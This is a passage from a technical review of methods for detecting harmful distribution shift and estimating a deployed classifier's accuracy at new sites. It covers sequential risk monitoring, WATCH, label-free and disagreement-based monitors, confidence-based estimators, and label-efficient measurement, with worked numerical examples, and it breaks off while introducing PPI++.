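If labels eventually arrive, a team can monitor harm directly. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, proposed raising an alarm only when the model's error at the target exceeds its error at the source by more than a tolerance that the team chooses, such as 5 percentage points. Statisticians call the expected error the risk, so this is known as risk monitoring. Because the target may keep changing, the method follows the running risk, which is the average of the expected errors over the first t target cases:

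running risk = (1/t) · (expected error on case 1 + … + expected error on case t)

An ordinary confidence interval has its stated error rate only if the analyst looks once, at a sample size fixed in advance. If the analyst recomputes the interval after each batch of labels and raises an alarm once the whole interval lies above the limit, every further look adds to the risk of a false alarm. The risk grows more slowly than with separate weekly samples, because successive looks share data, but it still grows. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated this with an ordinary 90% lower bound. The bound was wrong about 10% of the time at any single sample size, but when they kept checking as the data came in, the share of runs with at least one error soon passed 10%.

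A Bonferroni correction across looks would prevent this, but it doesn't account for their overlap, so the test is less powerful than it could be.

Anytime-valid bounds hold at every sample size simultaneously, so the analyst can check the results as often as they like and stop at any point. One way to construct them is through betting. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts a fair game with $1 and cannot go into debt has at most a 1-in-c chance of ever reaching $c. The method assigns one gambler to each possible error rate, who bets that the true rate is higher. When a gambler's wealth reaches $40, the analyst rules out that error rate, and the lower bound is the smallest rate not ruled out. The gambler assigned to the true rate is playing a fair game, so the chance of ever ruling out that rate is at most 1 in 40, or 2.5%.

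Podkopaev and Ramdas compute an upper bound U on the source error from a fixed set of labelled source cases, then update an anytime-valid lower bound L on the target error as labels arrive. They raise an alarm when

L > U + tolerance

If each bound fails with probability at most 2.5%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The betting bound above requires a constant error rate, so for a drifting target the method uses another anytime-valid bound, which applies to the running risk. The method works for any model and any kind of shift, including concept shift. It requires only that cases are independent and that the error on a single case has an upper limit.

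One experiment used a digit classifier trained on clean images and then given altered ones, with the tolerance set at 10 points. Only moving the digits within the frame was consistently harmful, although to a person this alteration looks the mildest. Another experiment involved monitoring a model that returns a set of possible labels for each photograph. Of three levels of added fog, only the heaviest consistently reduced the share of sets containing the right label by more than 5 points.

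The guarantee covers false alarms but not missed harmful shifts. In their simulations with 1,000 labelled source cases, U was about 2.5 points above the measured source error. With a tolerance of 5 points, a target error 6 points above the source error is harmful by their definition, but the test would probably never detect it, however many target labels were collected.

The running average also makes the test slow to react after a long good period. If a model is wrong on 10% of its first 1,000 cases and 30% of later cases, the running average passes 15% only after another 333 cases. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every case, so that some tests contain only recent data. This weakens the guarantee, which then limits how often false alarms occur on average instead of the chance that one ever occurs. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023)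 presents a later method for the same problem, with an expected delay that is shorter when the error has risen more.

The main obstacle is the need for labels. Late labels only delay the alarm, but labels collected selectively, such as those from biopsies of suspicious lesions, can mislead. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses Podkopaev and Ramdas's test as its benchmark.

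### WATCH: allowing for mild covariate shift

An alarm about rising error doesn't show what caused the rise. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) combines two monitors to distinguish covariate shift from concept shift. The main monitor needs the true label of every target case it uses.

WATCH builds on conformal prediction, which uses labelled source cases to turn a model's single prediction into a range that should contain the truth at a chosen rate, such as 90%. For each new case, the main monitor measures the model's error and calculates a p-value, which is roughly the share of source cases with an error at least as large. If nothing has changed, these p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The monitor tests this with a martingale, a running record of fair bets against an even spread. One of these bets multiplies the monitor's wealth by 1.5 − p, which averages exactly 1 if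 p is evenly spread. A p-value of 0.05 multiplies the wealth by 1.45, so thirteen in a row would turn 1 into more than 100. By Ville's inequality, an alarm set at 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever going off if nothing has changed.

Earlier conformal monitors raised alarms about any departure from the original data. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that one of them behaved much the same under a slow harmless drift as under a slow harmful one. WATCH, by Prinster and colleagues, addresses this by weighting the source cases. Alongside its main monitor, it runs a second one that compares only inputs and needs no labels. When the second monitor detects a change, WATCH trains a domain classifier to estimate each source case's importance weight, which is how much more common such an input is at the target than at the source. The main monitor then computes its p-values from the weighted cases. If the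 clinic now has more older patients, for example, older source patients count for more, and the large errors typical of their age no longer look unusual.

If the change is a covariate shift and the weights are accurate, the p-values are evenly spread again and the main monitor stays quiet. Prinster and colleagues interpret the two monitors together:

| Input monitor | Main monitor | Interpretation |
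|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Quiet | Mild covariate shift |
| Alarm | Alarm | Covariate shift too extreme for the weights to correct |
| Quiet | Alarm | Concept shift |

In a test on a survey of medical spending, the mix of people changed after the first 500 cases. The model's ranges still contained the true value at least 90% of the time, so by that measure the shift was harmless. The unweighted monitor raised an alarm anyway, but WATCH did not. For concept shifts on the same survey, WATCH took an average of 116 cases to raise an alarm, compared with 537 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's test at the same 1% false-alarm rate. On two other datasets, the averages were 190 against 603 and 173 against 803. When both methods had to limit only the average frequency of false alarms, WATCH's advantage was much smaller: 102 cases against 111 on the medical survey, and 156 against 154 and 143 against 193 on the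 other two datasets.

WATCH defines harm differently from Podkopaev and Ramdas. It treats a covariate shift as harmless if reweighting keeps the ranges reliable, even if the model has become less accurate on average. Suppose a model is wrong for 5% of younger patients and 20% of older ones. If the share of older patients rises from 20% to 80%, the overall error rises from 8% to 17%. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, Podkopaev and Ramdas's test would eventually raise an alarm, but WATCH would not if its weights were accurate. A hospital that cares about the total number of wrong diagnoses should therefore not rely on WATCH alone.

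In one simulation, Prinster and colleagues estimated WATCH's weights with a classifier too simple for the task. The prediction ranges then contained the true value more often than intended, and WATCH raised an alarm about a shift that it could have handled with a better classifier.

The diagnosis works best when only one thing has changed. If covariate shift and concept shift occur together, both monitors raise an alarm, and the diagnosis from the table is extreme covariate shift. Label shift, which usually involves both changes, can produce the same result. Since Butler and colleagues judge joint shifts to be the usual case in healthcare, staff should check some labels before settling on a cause when both monitors raise an alarm. The false-alarm guarantee is also only approximate in practice. It requires either fresh source cases for each p-value or a source sample large enough to match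 the source distribution almost exactly, but WATCH reuses one fixed sample.

### Replacing true errors with predicted errors

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) adapt risk monitoring to sites with no labels. They train a second model, the error estimator, on labelled source cases to predict how wrong the first model will be on a given input. This can be easier than the original task. For example, if the first model does badly on one group of patients, the estimator only has to recognise that group.

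The simplest version uses predicted errors instead of true ones in Podkopaev and Ramdas's test. This works poorly when the error estimator is inaccurate, as it usually was in Amoukou and colleagues' experiments, where it explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in error on four tabular datasets. They therefore use the estimator only to separate high-error cases from the rest. They set one threshold on the true error, above which a case counts as high-error, and another on the predicted error, above which they flag the case. Using labelled source cases, they choose the pair of thresholds that catches the largest share of high-error cases while keeping wrongly flagged cases to at most 20% of those flagged.

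Suppose 120 of every 1,000 source cases have a high error. The estimator flags 100 of the 1,000, 80 correctly and 20 wrongly. At the target site it flags 180 of every 1,000. The method assumes wrongly flagged cases are no more common at the target than at the source, so at most 20 of the 180 are wrong and at least 160 have a high error. Ignoring margins for sampling error, the first version of the test raises an alarm because 160 exceeds the source's 120 by more than the tolerance. A second, more powerful version compares 160 with the 80 correctly flagged at the source. Both use anytime-valid bounds, so under this assumption the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below the chosen limit.

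In the second version, the 20 wrongly flagged cases cancel out, because checking whether 180 − 20 exceeds 80 is the same as checking whether 180 exceeds 100. Apart from the margins, the test only checks whether the estimator flags a larger share of cases than before. The source labels determine which cases count as high-error, but there is no check at the target that the newly flagged cases are real errors.

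The assumption is also stricter than it appears. If one flagged case in five is wrong at both sites, then 36 of the 180 are wrong, not 20, leaving 144 correctly flagged high-error cases. The error has still risen in this example, so the alarm is correct. A false alarm becomes likely if the target site has many more patients whom the estimator flags but for whom the model predicts well. Amoukou and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption does not always hold exactly, but they found only small violations in their experiments.

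The team tested the second version on more than 7,000 artificial shifts in the four tabular datasets, created by removing part of one group's data before training and then gradually reintroducing that group. This version detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. The first, simple version detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. These results are not fully comparable, because the team decided which shifts were harmful by running each version's own test with true errors. That test classed 2,971 shifts as harmful for the first version and 1,218 for the second.

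A harder test used US census data. The team trained a model for each state in 2014 to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then ran it on the other states' data from 2014 to 2018. The method detected 48% of harmful shifts, while the simple version detected 1%. Only 2% of the method's alarms were false. Any increase in error counted as harmful, so some of the missed shifts may have been very small. Even so, the absence of an alarm was weak evidence that the model still worked.

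The method also depends on how well its estimator predicts error. When Badea and colleagues tried a batch version on their X-ray classifiers, it predicted Brier harm no better than the baseline. Their estimators explained only 6% and 8% of the variation in error, and they do not regard the result as a fair test of the method. A team can measure how much variation its own estimator explains on held-out source cases before relying on the alarms.

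### Monitoring disagreement between plausible models

Many models can fit the same source data about equally well. They agree on familiar inputs but may disagree on inputs that the source data hardly cover. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use this disagreement in a method called D3M (disagreement-driven deterioration monitoring).

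The developers train a neural network whose last layer produces a probability distribution over possible class scores instead of a single score per class. Sampling from this distribution gives the predictions of many plausible alternative models without training any of them. The developers then draw a batch of held-out source inputs, sample several sets of alternative predictions, count how often each set disagrees with the model's own predictions, and record the highest count. They repeat this for many batches to see how much disagreement is normal. At the target, the monitor computes the highest count for an equally large batch and raises an alarm if it is at or above, say, the 95th percentile of the source values. If the highest count is at most 12 in 95% of source batches of 50, a target batch with a highest count of 17 sets off the alarm.

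The target site needs only the network and the stored disagreement rates, not labels or training data. This helps when privacy rules prevent a hospital from sharing its patient records.

Nguyen and colleagues compared how often D3M and other methods detected three harmful shifts in batches of 10, 20 and 50 inputs. The other methods included Detectron, an earlier disagreement method that has to train further models at the target site using the original training data, and black-box shift detection, an output test.

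| Method | Heart disease records from other hospitals | New set of everyday photographs | Lymph-node slides from other hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 38%, 25%, 69% | 40%, 45%, 74% | 89%, 93%, 99% |
| Detectron | 24%, 57%, 82% | 37%, 54%, 83% | 97%, 100%, 96% |
| Output test | 13%, 22%, 46% | 7%, 5%, 12% | 16%, 38%, 87% |

D3M was usually less sensitive than Detectron with 20 or 50 inputs, a tradeoff for not needing the training data. Its results also varied widely, with a spread of 33 points either side of the 69% on the heart records. The averages leave out runs in which D3M raised too many false alarms on source data. A team can run the same check before deployment, but may have to adjust the settings and train again if its monitor fails.

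The more important test is whether D3M avoids flagging harmless shifts. Nguyen and colleagues ran it on GEMINI, a set of hospital records, with a model that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. The records had changed since 2017, but the model's performance had hardly fallen. Three measures of distance between distributions flagged the change often, while D3M did not. They then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on data with a growing share of patients over 85. The model's performance fell, and D3M detected the shift more often as that share grew.

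Nguyen and colleagues state that disagreement works as a signal if the deterioration comes from covariate shift. Even then, disagreement is only indirect evidence of error. The alternative models may be wrong where the deployed model is right, which causes a false alarm, or they may make the same mistake as the deployed model, which causes a miss. After the change in sepsis criteria, models trained on the old definition could agree about a patient and all be wrong.

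Like the tests in the previous section, Amoukou and colleagues' method cannot detect a pure concept shift, because its error estimator uses only the inputs. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) confirmed on records of 1.37 million loans that such a shift leaves simpler label-free signals exactly unchanged. Labels in consumer credit can take 12 to 36 months to arrive, so a lender relying on those signals could miss the shift for years.

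## Estimating accuracy at a site without labels

The monitors in the previous section raise an alarm when a model has probably become worse, but a hospital deciding whether to adopt a model needs a figure, such as the share of diagnoses it will get right. Most ways to estimate this share without labels use either the model's confidence (the probability it gives to the class it predicts) or the agreement between several models.

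### Average confidence

The simplest estimate is the average confidence over the m unlabelled target cases:

estimated accuracy = (confidence on case 1 + … + confidence on case m) / m

If a model is 90% confident about each of 1,000 scans, and its probabilities are calibrated at the target site, about 900 of its predictions are right. But neural networks are usually overconfident, so using their average confidence as an estimate of accuracy usually gives too high a number. If a network is 95% confident on average but right only 85% of the time, the estimate is 10 points too high.

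Temperature scaling reduces the problem. The analyst divides the network's raw class scores by a constant T before converting them to probabilities, choosing T so that the probabilities fit the labelled source cases. A T above 1 lowers the network's confidence. Garg and colleagues found that scaling cut the estimate's average error on satellite images from 33.5 to 12.8 percentage points. The remaining error is large because a network calibrated at the source is rarely calibrated at a new site.

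Average confidence estimates accuracy correctly only if each level of confidence is as reliable at the target as at the source. The diagnostic test from the first section has a source confidence of 82% in a positive result and 89% in a negative one. At the target, 27% of its results are positive, so its average confidence is 0.27 × 82% + 0.73 × 89%, or 87%. The estimated error is therefore 13%, which is correct under covariate shift, but under label shift the true error is 19%.

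### Correcting confidence with source labels

Difference of confidences (DoC) measures the overconfidence at the source and subtracts it at the target:

estimated target accuracy = average target confidence − (average source confidence − source accuracy)

This is right if the model is equally overconfident at both sites.

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), from Garg and colleagues, counts cases instead of averaging probabilities. Using labelled source cases that the model was not trained on, the analyst finds a threshold t such that

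share of source cases with confidence below t = source error

and then applies the same threshold at the target:

estimated target error = share of target cases with confidence below t

Suppose a model is right on eight of these ten source cases, and the analyst has ten unlabelled target cases:

| Site | Confidence on each case | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 | 86.7% |
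| Target | 0.98, 0.96, 0.94, 0.90, 0.84, 0.78, 0.72, 0.66, 0.60, 0.52 | 79.0% |

Average confidence gives an estimated target accuracy of 79%. DoC subtracts the 6.7 points by which source confidence exceeds source accuracy, giving 72%. ATC uses a threshold of 0.75 because two source cases fall below it, the same as the number of source errors. Four target cases fall below 0.75, so ATC estimates 60%. The source cases below the threshold don't have to be the misclassified ones, because ATC matches only the number of cases.

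The ATC estimate changes more here because each case that crosses the threshold counts as a whole error. If one case's confidence falls from 0.80 to 0.70 and crosses the threshold, average confidence over ten cases falls by 1 percentage point, but the ATC estimate falls by 10. ATC also needs finely graded confidence scores. The diagnostic test has only two levels, and no threshold puts 15% of source cases below it.

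Garg and colleagues compared the methods after temperature scaling. The table shows the average absolute difference between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. The ATC column uses entropy, which depends on all the class probabilities, instead of the highest probability alone.

| Target data | Average confidence | DoC | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs from new collections | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
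| Satellite images | 12.8 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Animals, familiar subgroups | 10.5 | 10.1 | 4.2 |
| Animals, new subgroups | 26.1 | 25.7 | 11.4 |

In the last row, the test data had the same classes as the training data but different kinds of animal within them, as if a model had learned "dog" from some breeds and then had to recognise others. ATC was still the best of the three, but its average error of 11 points is too large for most decisions.

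Garg and colleagues also studied ATC in a simple setting where a classifier uses two features. One always indicates the class, and the other only tends to accompany it, as a pen mark beside a mole might accompany melanoma. They proved that ATC estimates accuracy correctly if only the strength of that association changes at the target. If the reliable feature also covers a narrower range there, ATC can overestimate accuracy.

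### Agreement between models

Two networks agree on a case if they predict the same class, so an analyst can measure their agreement without labels. Baek, Jiang and colleagues, in *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022), plotted agreement at the source against agreement at the target for many pairs of networks. On six of their eight main datasets the points lay close to a straight line, and the networks' accuracies lay close to almost the same line. An analyst can therefore fit the line to agreement,

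Φ⁻¹(target agreement) = a · Φ⁻¹(source agreement) + b

and then use the same a and b to convert a network's source accuracy into an estimate of its target accuracy. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which makes the relation straighter. For photographs with artificial fog, a was 0.87 and b was −0.24. A network with 90% accuracy on clear photographs would then have an estimated accuracy of 81% in fog. The line through the networks' true accuracies gives 80%.

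A refined version also uses each network's agreement with the others, and needs at least three networks. Its average error was between 0.3 and 3.9 points on the eight datasets where the linear relation was strong. On lymph-node slides from other hospitals, where the linear relation was very weak, its error was 5.5 points, compared with 11.9 for ATC.

The method requires agreement and accuracy to follow the same line. An analyst can check whether the agreement points form a line, but not whether accuracy follows it. With ATC, an analyst can check even less. Baek and colleagues found that the lines matched only for neural networks. With random forests and other older models, the two lines had different slopes, so a team that maps crops with a random forest should not use this method. A team with one neural network can use copies saved at different stages of its training. In two tests, using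 such copies gave average errors of 2.2 and 3.6 points.

### An upper bound on the error

An estimate with a small average error can still be far too optimistic at a particular site. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, therefore calculate an upper limit on the target error. They train a second model, the critic, to agree with the deployed model at the source and disagree with it as often as possible at the target. If a simple critic can do this, the true labels might follow a similar pattern, and the deployed model could be badly wrong. On held-out cases, the analyst computes

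discrepancy = share of target cases where the two disagree − share of source cases where they disagree

With n source cases and m target cases, the following bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ, under a condition explained below:

target error ≤ source error + discrepancy + √( (n + 4m) · ln(1/δ) / (2nm) )

Suppose the source error is 10%, and the critic disagrees with the model on 3% of source cases and 25% of target cases. With 1,000 cases from each site and δ = 1%, the upper limit on target error is 10% + (25% − 3%) + 11% = 43%.

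The condition is that the model's true error rises by no more than the discrepancy the critic found. Apart from the allowance for sampling error, this is the same as the bound itself, so the theorem is only as good as the reasons for believing the condition. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that real labels are not chosen to make the model fail, whereas the critic is trained to do exactly that. They limit the critic to linear functions of the network's internal features or of its outputs. They tested the bound on 11 image datasets:

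| Method | Tests where the true error was no higher than predicted | Average error of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10% | 10.9 points |
| DoC | 17% | 10.6 points |
| ATC | 29% | 6.7 points |
| Bound, critic using outputs | 99% | 14.9 points |
| Bound, critic using features | 100% | 28.1 points |

Average thresholded confidence (ATC) overestimated accuracy in 71% of tests. The bound almost never overestimated accuracy, but it often underestimated it by a wide margin.

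These results exclude networks trained to make source and target features indistinguishable. Such training makes it hard for a critic to treat the two sites differently, and the output-based bound held in only 75% of tests on these networks. D3M, described in the previous section, also uses disagreement, but only to raise an alarm.

### Errors in the predicted class mix

A model can be confident while predicting the classes in the wrong proportions. If it labels 10% of fields as sunflower when 40% are sunflower, at least 30% of all its labels are wrong. In *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport*, Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023) found that the error in estimating accuracy from average confidence on altered photographs rose strongly with this gap between predicted and true proportions.

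Lu and colleagues assume that the proportions of each label at the target are close to the source's, because the true target proportions are unknown. Their method, confidence optimal transport (COT), assigns each target case a label so that the labels occur in the source's proportions. Of the assignments that meet this condition, it chooses the one with the highest sum of the model's probabilities for the assigned labels. The estimated error is the average of 1 minus the probability of the assigned label.

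Suppose half the source fields are wheat and half sunflower, and the model is 90% confident that each of ten target fields is wheat. Average confidence gives an estimated error of 10%. COT has to label five of the fields as sunflower to match the source proportions, each with a probability of 10%, so its estimate is (5 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.9) / 10 = 50%. This is a useful warning if the new district has the same crop mix as the old one, but if its farmers grow only wheat, the model has made no errors.

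### Comparisons and methods from 2026

*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared many of these methods on 18 shifts between image datasets. The average error was 12.3 points for average confidence, 12.7 for DoC, 8.5 for ATC, 7.7 for COT, and 6.7 for a version of COT with a threshold like ATC's.

Their own method, FRAP, had an average error of 6.5 points. It combines the model's predictions with those of CLIP, a large public model that matches images with text, and measures how well the original predictions fit the combination. Replacing CLIP's predictions with random ones raised the error only to 8.1 points, so using CLIP reduced it by less than 2 points. FRAP was the best method on 6 of the 18 shifts. On handwritten digits, its error was 12.4 points, compared with 2.0 for average confidence, so a good average ranking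 is little help in choosing a method for a particular site.

MOVAL is a free software tool that addresses class imbalance. Networks trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident when they predict a common class and underconfident when they predict a rare one. A single correction can make the overall average right while leaving the average for each class wrong. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) therefore fit a separate temperature, difference or threshold for each predicted class.

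Suppose a skin model predicts "benign" for 90% of source patients, with 98% confidence and 95% accuracy. It predicts "malignant" for the other 10%, with 55% confidence and 65% accuracy. At the target site, it predicts "malignant" for 40% of patients, with the same confidence in each class. Ordinary DoC estimates 79% accuracy, while DoC with a separate correction for each class estimates 83%.

The 83% is correct only if each kind of prediction is as reliable as before, which is usually not the case under label shift. In the diagnostic test example, the share of positive results that were correct fell from 82% to 33%. The MOVAL paper describes the method as fairly robust to changes in class proportions, but its results suggest limits. When a test set contained only the two rarest of ten classes, class-by-class correction reduced the average error from 27.0 points to 21.7, which is still very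 large.

MOVAL also averages the corrected probabilities from several confidence measures, such as the highest probability and the entropy. The team tested it in 6,572 settings across three classification tasks and three segmentation tasks, in which the model marks the pixels that belong to a structure such as a brain lesion. The table gives average absolute errors in points out of 100.

| Task | Measure estimated | Best existing method | MOVAL |
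|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions from seven other collections | Accuracy | 6.9 | 3.9 |
| All three classification tasks | Accuracy | 4.86 | 3.09 |
| | AUC | 10.33 | 8.08 |
| | F1 | 20.63 | 14.81 |
| | Precision | 27.32 | 24.10 |
| Segmentation in 2D | F1 | 7.05 | 3.44 |
| Segmentation in 3D | F1 | 16.13 | 7.74 |

The reported 43% reduction for real-world classification is the skin-lesion result, and the two segmentation results are reductions of 51% and 52%. The estimates of accuracy are fairly good, but those of precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) are too poor to use on their own.

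The choice of confidence measure explains some of the improvement. On the skin lesions, ordinary ATC had an error of only 4.9 points when it used a different measure, energy, which is computed from the network's raw scores. The tests were also easier in some ways than real deployment. Of the 197 shifts in the classification tasks, 190 were artificial alterations of everyday photographs. The team chose a different combination of methods for each task and measure, and someone with a new task and no target labels would not know which combination works best.

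### Faults in the data pipeline

Confidence may also fall because the software that prepares the inputs has broken. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts which users of a music service will cancel. If users really listen less, more of them will cancel. The inputs look similar when the software fails to link users to their listening records and fills in zeros, but cancellations will not rise.

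They compared two estimates of the model's F1 score. One reweights labelled source cases to match the target inputs, treating the whole change as a change in the population. The other matches target cases to source cases and keeps the source labels, treating the whole change as a fault. The baseline assumes that performance has not changed. The errors, in points out of 100, were:

| What changed | Baseline | Population change assumed | Fault assumed |
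|---|---|---|---|
| Users' behaviour | 12 | 1 | 41 |
| Link to listening records | 9 | 16 | 5 |
| Both | 6 | 11 | 36 |

Each estimate was good when its assumption held and worse than the baseline otherwise.

Leest and colleagues propose reproducing both changes on the labelled source data. If the analyst sees in the logs that age is now missing from 60% of target records, they delete it from 60% of source records and fill the gaps as the live system does. They then reweight the source cases using only features the fault did not affect, run the model, and compare its predictions with the known labels. When data were missing from the music service's records, the resulting accuracy estimates were off by an average of 3.0 points, compared with 4.9 for reweighting alone and 13.5 for the baseline.

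The same procedure can estimate how much a repair would help. In one simulated week, a failed link affected many users' profiles, but fixing it would hardly have improved the model. Correcting a smaller fault in the payment data would have helped most.

The team tested the method mainly on artificial faults and assumed that engineers had already identified them. A hospital would need logs detailed enough to tell a lost laboratory feed from a change in which tests doctors order. In a simulation of twelve weeks, the method also missed a sharp fall in performance when the cancellation rate nearly doubled.

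### What an estimate can justify

Like the label-free tests and monitors in earlier sections, these estimates miss a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged, such as the change in sepsis criteria. A model can also make wrong predictions with high confidence when the inputs have changed, as one trained on crops in northern France might in Réunion.

The estimates are most credible when little except the recording equipment has changed. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues advise MOVAL's users to make sure that labels mean the same thing at both sites and that the patient populations, and ideally the class proportions, are similar. Under those conditions, a low estimate is a good reason to delay deployment, and a team responsible for several sites can use the estimates to decide where to collect labels first. Li and colleagues recommend manual review or extra labels if the estimate falls below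 the required level, if different confidence measures produce very different estimates, or if the estimated class proportions are far from those at the source site.

A high estimate is weaker evidence, because the methods tend to overestimate accuracy. Suppose a hospital requires 85% accuracy and the estimate is 88%. Even the best methods in the 18-shift comparison were wrong by 6 or 7 points on average, so the true accuracy could easily be below 85%. Rosenfeld and Garg's bound is more cautious, but it would rarely confirm that the model meets the requirement. With 1,000 cases from each site, the bound allows 11 points for sampling error alone, so even with no discrepancy, the model would need a source error of about 4% or less.

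An overall accuracy estimate also doesn't show how reliable a particular kind of prediction is. A clinic that sends patients for biopsy when the model predicts cancer needs to know what fraction of those predictions are right. MOVAL's estimates of this fraction, called precision, were off by an average of 24 points. Its designers recommend confirming such an estimate with a modest labelled sample if the disease is very rare or its prevalence differs between the sites.

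## Measuring performance with a few labels

A team that can label even a few cases at the target site can estimate the model's error there without assuming what kind of shift has occurred. If the team picks the cases at random, the share the model gets wrong is an unbiased estimate of the target error under covariate shift, label shift, concept shift or any mixture of them. The estimate still has sampling error, which shrinks as the team adds labels.

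### What a random sample buys

With n random labels and an accuracy of a, the approximate 95% margin is

margin = 1.96 · √( a(1 − a) / n )

At 85% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 50 labels, 5 with 200 and 2 with 1,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels.

Even a very small labeled sample can estimate accuracy about as well as the label-free methods in the previous section. The best method in the 18-shift comparison was wrong by 6.5 points on average. About 20 random labels give the same average error when the model's accuracy is 85%, and just under 40 do when it is 50%.

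A site needs more labels when its estimated accuracy is close to the required level. If the hospital that requires 85% accuracy got its estimate of 88% from 200 random labels, the margin of error would be 4.5 points, so the true accuracy could still be below 85%. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 450 labels.

The formula fails when errors are very rare. If a model makes no mistakes on 50 cases, the calculated margin is zero, yet a model with a true error rate of 5.8% would get all 50 right one time in twenty. An exact binomial interval avoids this problem.

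The sample also has to be random, because labels from roadside fields only measure performance on roadside fields. The team may learn little more from 200 labelled pixels in 20 fields than from 20 labels, because the model tends to be right or wrong about a whole field at once.

Measuring sensitivity, the share of ill people whom the model detects, takes many more labels than measuring accuracy, because only ill people count toward it. If 2% of patients have the disease, 1,000 random labels include about 20 of them. At a sensitivity of 80%, the margin of error is then about 18 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points requires about 246 ill patients, or roughly 12,300 random labels. The same arithmetic applies to detecting a crop grown in 2% of fields.

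### Choosing which cases to label

A team can reduce the cost by using the model's predictions to decide where to look. Suppose a model predicts "ill" for 500 of 10,000 patients, and doctors check 100 random patients from each group:

| Model's prediction | Patients | Checked | Found ill | Estimated ill in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 500 | 100 | 40 | 200 |
| Healthy | 9,500 | 100 | 1 | 95 |

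The model caught 40 of the 41 ill patients the doctors found, which suggests a sensitivity of 98%. But each checked patient in the first group represents 5 patients, and each in the second group represents 95. After reweighting, the model caught an estimated 200 of 295 ill patients, a sensitivity of 68%.

Precision, calculated from the first row alone, is 40%, with a margin of about 10 points. The sensitivity estimate is much less certain because it depends on a single missed patient. It would have been 51% if the doctors had found two missed patients, and 100% if they had found none. A team that cares about missed cases should therefore use most of its labels on patients the model classifies as healthy, especially those with higher risk scores.

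For overall accuracy, it helps to label more of the cases on which the model is likely to be wrong. *Active Testing* (2021) warns that labelling the least certain cases will probably overestimate the model's loss, because those cases are harder than average, and it removes the bias by weighting. In the version that *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) describes, the analyst gives each unlabelled case a score for how useful its label would be, then draws cases with probability proportional to that score. If the analyst draws M cases with replacement from a pool of N, and case i has probability q of being picked at each draw, an unbiased estimate is

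estimated error = (1/M) · sum over drawn cases of (error on case i) / (N · q)

A case that was twice as likely as another to be selected for labeling counts half as much in the estimate. Every case needs some chance of selection, or the estimate will leave out part of the site.

The gain depends on how the analyst divides the labels between uncertain and confident cases. Suppose a model is uncertain about 10% of cases. It is wrong on half of those and on 5% of the rest, so its overall error is 9.5%. With 100 random labels, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is 2.9 points. Putting 20 labels on the uncertain cases and 80 on the others reduces it to 2.5, about what 140 random labels would give. A 50–50 split gives 2.9 again, because the confident cases make up most of the site and get too few labels. Without reweighting the two groups to match their shares of the site's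 cases, the 50–50 split would give an estimated error of about 28%.

### Prediction-powered inference

The unlabelled cases can also contribute directly. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to combine a small labelled sample with many machine predictions to get confidence intervals that are valid however accurate the predictions are.

To measure a model's error this way, the team needs a proxy, which is a cheap guess at whether the model is wrong on a given case. For example, it could run a larger model that is too slow for daily use and guess "wrong" whenever the two disagree. Let e be 1 if the deployed model is wrong on a case and 0 if it is right, and let g be the proxy's guess at e. For any population,

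average e = average g + average (e − g)

The first term needs no labels, so the team can estimate it from all N unlabelled cases. The second is the proxy's bias, which the team estimates from n labelled cases:

estimated error = (average g over unlabelled cases) + (average of e − g over labelled cases)

Suppose the proxy flags 12% of 10,000 unlabelled cases. On 100 labelled cases, the model is wrong 15 times but the proxy flags only 11. The proxy therefore underestimates the error rate by about 4 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 12% + 4% = 16%.

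If g is 1 minus the model's confidence, this formula is the same as the one for difference of confidences (DoC) in the previous section, except that the correction comes from labelled target cases instead of labelled source cases. The team therefore doesn't have to assume that the model is equally overconfident at both sites, and only needs the labelled target cases to be a random sample.

The standard error follows from the variances of the two terms:

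(standard error)² = Var(g)/N + Var(e − g)/n

If the true error rate is 15% and the team has 100 labels, an estimate from the labels alone has a standard error of √(0.15 × 0.85/100), or 3.6 percentage points. If the team also has a proxy that is right in 96% of cases and unbiased overall, the proxy misses an error in 2% of cases and raises a false alarm in 2%. Then e − g is 1 in 2% of cases, −1 in 2% and 0 in the rest, so its variance is 0.04. Using the proxy reduces the standard error to √(0.04/100), or 2.0 points. Sampling error in 10,000 unlabelled cases raises it only to 2.03 points.

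If the proxy is right 90% of the time, the variance of e − g is 0.10 and the standard error is 3.2 points, hardly better than using the labels alone. If it is right 85% of the time, the standard error is 3.9 points, so the proxy makes the estimate worse. Guessing that the model is never wrong would also be right 85% of the time.

### How good the proxy has to be

*PPI++* (2023) reduces the damage from a poor proxy by giving it a weight, λ:

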